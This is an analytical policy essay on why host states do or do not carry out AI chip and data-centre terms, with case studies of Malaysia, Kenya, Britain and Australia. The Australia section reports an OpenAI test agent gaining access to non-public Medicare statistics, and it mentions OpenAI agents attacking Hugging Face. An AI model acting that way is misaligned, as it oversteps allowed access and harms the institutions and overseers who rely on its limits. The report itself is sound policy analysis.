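The legal status of Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States was unclear. Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026). In June, The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the agreement as unratified, which suggests that it had not been entirely abandoned. Members of parliament were still arguing about its clauses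 in November.

By late July Malaysia again had a tariff advantage to lose. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reported that the country's US tariff was lower than its regional rivals', but that the rate depended on promised reforms against forced labour. Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reported that Malaysia had two years to meet its commitments. The government had dismissed the agreement when the tariff advantage disappeared, and it was planning reforms once the advantage returned. This would be expected if the reward mattered more than commitment, although the court ruling also gave Malaysia a good legal argument for walking away.

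The chip permit did not depend on the tariff deal. It was already part of Malaysian law three months before the deal, and customs seized the 72 servers three months after Johari declared the deal void. But Malaysia may have enforced the permit mainly to protect its supply of American chips, so this enforcement does not prove that the government wanted the rule for its own sake.

### "We will comply"

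In November 2026 the United States imposed its new licence requirement on chips bound for Malaysia. On 24 November it also blacklisted Megaspeed, the Singapore company that officials suspected of smuggling, and six related entities. Malaysia disputed part of the list, saying that only two of the three entities listed under Malaysia were Malaysian. But within days its trade ministry had asked the Malaysian Investment Development Authority to tell data-centre operators not to host the blacklisted companies, lease them space or provide them with services.

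Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the American rules, "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Malaysia is the clearest case of a host state acting on terms it did not write and had little wish to adopt. It is also a fairly easy case, because sending a notice takes almost no effort. No public evidence yet shows whether the operators obeyed. The agency that sent the notice exists to attract investment, so it may not be eager to look for violations.

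Full compliance might not be very damaging either. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in its worst case, the American restrictions could reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumed that data centres would be disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction would be postponed.

Anwar told parliament on 1 December that he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he would not accept a rule that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. It is unclear which American text he had in mind, because the condition he described covers chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule covers chips shipped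 to data centres there.

He said he accepted because Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. By Drazen's definition, this is close to an admission that Malaysia did not own the condition. The United States was the largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China invested about 38 billion and was Malaysia's largest trading partner. An opposition member of parliament, Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal, had asked in November whether Malaysia would have to impose sanctions on China whenever Washington did.

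Malaysia may also have lacked information. On 10 November Johari said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company, and Anwar said Malaysia had still received no formal request. Yet the US Commerce Department had reportedly held a classified warning about Megaspeed since May. Singapore, which investigated the company in 2025, complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans.

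Singapore's position shows how a state can help another country without adopting its rules. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against companies that broke its own laws or used Singapore to get round those controls. Singapore also let American officials inspect Megaspeed's site in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia similarly promised an independent review under Malaysian law. A government can defend acting under its own law to its parliament more easily than carrying out an American order.

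### Kenya and the payment guarantee

President William Ruto announced Kenya's largest AI project during a state visit to Washington in May 2024. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned to invest $1 billion in a data centre powered by geothermal energy from the Rift Valley. The first phase would have a capacity of 100 megawatts, and the site might later grow to 1 gigawatt. The Biden administration had orchestrated the plan, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

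The companies wanted the Kenyan government to promise annual payments for a fixed amount of computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in NDTV's *Microsoft's $1 Billion Kenya Data Centre Project Halts Over Payment*. Such a guarantee moves much of the commercial risk to the state. For example, if Kenya promised $100 million a year and its agencies used only $40 million of computing, taxpayers would pay $60 million for unused capacity unless someone else bought it.

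Kenya's technology ministry wrote a proposal to obtain the money, but the Treasury did not approve it, unnamed officials told Semafor. The negotiators also considered partial guarantees and an escrow account that government spending on cloud services would have funded, according to Bénin Web TV's *Kenya : le méga Data Center de Microsoft et G42*. They did not reach a deal, and the planned opening date of May 2026 passed before construction started.

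Ruto blamed electricity, saying that switching on the data centre would mean cutting off "half the country". Thubron, in *Microsoft's $1 billion Kenya AI data center*, puts Kenya's installed capacity at 3 to 3.2 gigawatts and its record peak demand at 2.44 gigawatts. At its full size of 1 gigawatt, the data centre would have needed about a third of the installed capacity. But the first phase would have added only about 4% to peak demand, so a shortage of power is a weaker explanation for the failure to start. Overloaded transmission lines may have been part of the problem. Ruto also had a political reason to emphasise electricity, because he was seeking support for a $38 billion programme of energy and other infrastructure.

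John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, insisted in May that the project had "not failed or withdrawn" and that talks were continuing. The project was still stalled in September, when Microsoft gave responsibility for East Africa to an executive with a background in government relations (Whitehead, 2026, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*).

The president and the technology ministry seem to have wanted the data centre, but the Treasury, which would have had to pay, did not accept the terms. Its refusal may show a lack of ownership in the ministry that mattered most, though a finance ministry may also want a project and still refuse a guarantee it cannot afford. The search for a smaller guarantee suggests that price was a large part of the problem. The case offers little evidence about safety terms, because the reported dispute was over money and power.

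### Britain's announcements

Britain had more money and more influence over the announcement than Kenya, but still did not get its data centres. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, OpenAI, Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale announced a project called Stargate UK. OpenAI said it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England.

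The British government seems to have pushed for the project. Sources told the Guardian that ministers had hurriedly asked Nscale and OpenAI to work together because they needed a big announcement for the visit. Official records showed no meeting between either company and the local authority in North Tyneside, according to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026). Nscale said one of its executives had visited the area. OpenAI had apparently not visited the site before the announcement, according to Stan's *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (2026). The Guardian also found that £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment the government advertised was hypothetical.

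OpenAI paused the project in April 2026. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*) that it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy were right. By then, nobody had applied for planning permission to build more data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, according to Computer Weekly (*OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*).

Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reports that the government had designated five "AI Growth Zones", where developers would get help with planning permission and grid connections, but relief on energy costs would begin only in 2027. The government had also proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out, but withdrew the proposal after a backlash led by musicians and other artists. In Putnam's terms, ministers could not win domestic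 approval for part of what the developers wanted.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for the pause. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought the company was reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and perhaps putting pressure on ministers. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since other European countries had similar copyright problems. The company was also not planning to expand its main data centre in Texas, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*, and copyright can hardly explain that decision.

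A second project, at Loughton, north-east of London, got further than the first before running into trouble. Microsoft agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity there from Nscale but withdrew in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) links the decision to delays in getting a grid connection. Washington had also reportedly suspended the technology deal from Trump's visit.

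British ministers owned these plans in the sense that they wanted them and helped bring them about. But they could not order OpenAI to rent chips, and a grid connection takes years to build. The people who would have had to make Stargate UK work in North Tyneside apparently had little part in planning it.

### What Australia was not told

On 18 June 2026, during a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, an agent gained access to non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. The dates are from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

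Australia does not fit the definition of a host state well, because no known agreement depended on its officials. Neither its membership of the international testing network nor its pact with UK AISI ensured that OpenAI would report a breach promptly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

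The government then set up a task force, began a review of its computer systems and considered making companies report such incidents. Emails and text messages revealed "delays and worries in Canberra" during its response, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government still plainly wanted to act, but for nearly three months it had not known about the incident.

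A reporting law might have helped. The EU already has one, and OpenAI told the European Commission about its agents' July attack on Hugging Face before it told the public, but the two incidents differ too much to show that the law was the reason for the earlier disclosure. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia, so the government may face little opposition from the company if it legislates.

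### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who wrote the terms | Who had to act | What the state enacted or funded | Result by late 2026 | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia: chip permit | Malaysia, under US pressure | Customs | Permit rule, July 2025 | Seizures in June and October | Fear of losing American chips |
| Malaysia: trade agreement | Both governments, under threat of tariffs | Trade ministry and parliament | Unratified in June 2026 | Minister called it void, but its status was unclear | Court ruling removed the tariff advantage |
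| Malaysia: blacklist | United States | Investment agency and data-centre operators | Notice to operators | Operators' response unknown | Low cost, and American investment at stake |
| Kenya: data centre | Microsoft and G42, with US support | Treasury and power companies | No Treasury approval | No construction | Price of the guarantee, and electricity |
| Britain: data centres | British ministers and companies | Companies, planners and grid operators | Growth zones, with energy relief from 2027 | One project paused, and Microsoft out of the other | Grid delays, energy costs, company strategy |
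| Australia: Medicare breach | No known terms requiring a report | OpenAI, then Australian agencies | Task force and reviews | Reporting law under consideration | Lack of information |

Whether a state helped write the terms does not predict the results well. Malaysia acted on a blacklist it did not help write, while Britain failed to get data centres that its own ministers had promoted. If the third premise means that states left out of the drafting will feel less committed, Malaysia's reluctance to ask data centres about their Chinese customers supports it. But weak commitment did not stop Malaysia from carrying out the easier and more visible measures.

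Malaysia's missing disclosure rule is better evidence of weak ownership than any of the stalled data centres, because even if the United States provided money and inspectors, the Malaysian government might still prefer not to know who was renting the chips. By contrast, Kenya might well have started the first phase if the guarantee had been cheaper, and Microsoft might have stayed at Loughton if it had had a grid connection, though OpenAI might still have paused Stargate UK. Australia began to investigate once it had the information.

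The six cases in the table can show that an explanation is possible, but not how often it is right. Ownership, money, power, legal authority and information can each be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and three of the six cases come from one country. The cases are also not a random sample, because newspapers report a cancelled data centre or a smuggling scandal more readily than an inspection that found nothing wrong. Most of Malaysia's November measures were only weeks old in early December, and none of the cases involved an agreement that required a host state to test models.

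### What might help a host state carry out the terms

Domestic law is the best-supported feature here. Malaysia's permit gave customs officers a domestic rule they could enforce whether or not the trade agreement survived a challenge in an American court. A government can still leave the hardest parts of an agreement out of its own law, as Malaysia did with imports and data-centre users. Negotiators who want those parts carried out would need to ask for specific legislation before giving the reward, and then check that officials apply it.

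The law also needs an agency with money and a reason to enforce it. Malaysia could add chip permits to the work of a customs service that already had officers at the airport. An investment agency can issue a notice, but it is poorly suited to checking whether a large investor has ignored that notice. In Kenya, the Treasury's agreement mattered more than another announcement by the president. The companies might have saved two years by settling the size of the guarantee before the state visit.

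Joint drafting has advocates but little evidence behind it. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios in July that it was very important to include trusted partners in the process (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). He wanted them to be "applying similar standards" in controlling the technology, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A recent example of an imposed rule was the order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's models, which the Trump administration had just lifted.

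The UAE says it has already worked this way on chips. G42 runs what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which physically protects chips against diversion and controls who can log in to the systems. After Washington relaxed export rules for the UAE, Talal Al Kaissi, who heads G42's subsidiary Core42, said the company would still implement "what we designed" and that the US government and Microsoft had heavily informed the design, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). In March the US State Department had described the system as operational and made continued access to chips conditional on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

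Everyone quoted there benefits from saying that the controls work. The UAE also had other ways to win American favour. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes the country's part in the war, years of lobbying and a $500 million investment in a Trump family cryptocurrency company, although the White House denied any conflict of interest. G42 still needs Washington to renew its approval, so its commitment to the controls would be easier to judge if it kept them once it no longer needed that approval.

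Britain's experience suggests that joint drafting should include the people who have to carry out the agreement. Ministers and company heads can agree on a site without knowing when it will have electricity, but a grid operator or local planner could tell them. For chip controls, the equivalent people are customs officers and data-centre regulators, who are also the most likely to notice that a term is impossible to enforce.

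A share of the benefits gives a host state a reason to keep cooperating if it would lose that share by stopping. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States lost much of its appeal when every country got the same tariff. Chips and investment still give Malaysia a reason to cooperate, but Chinese customers give it a reason not to. If Washington wants Malaysian regulators to find out who rents the chips, it could offer faster licences to data centres that tell the regulators who their customers are.
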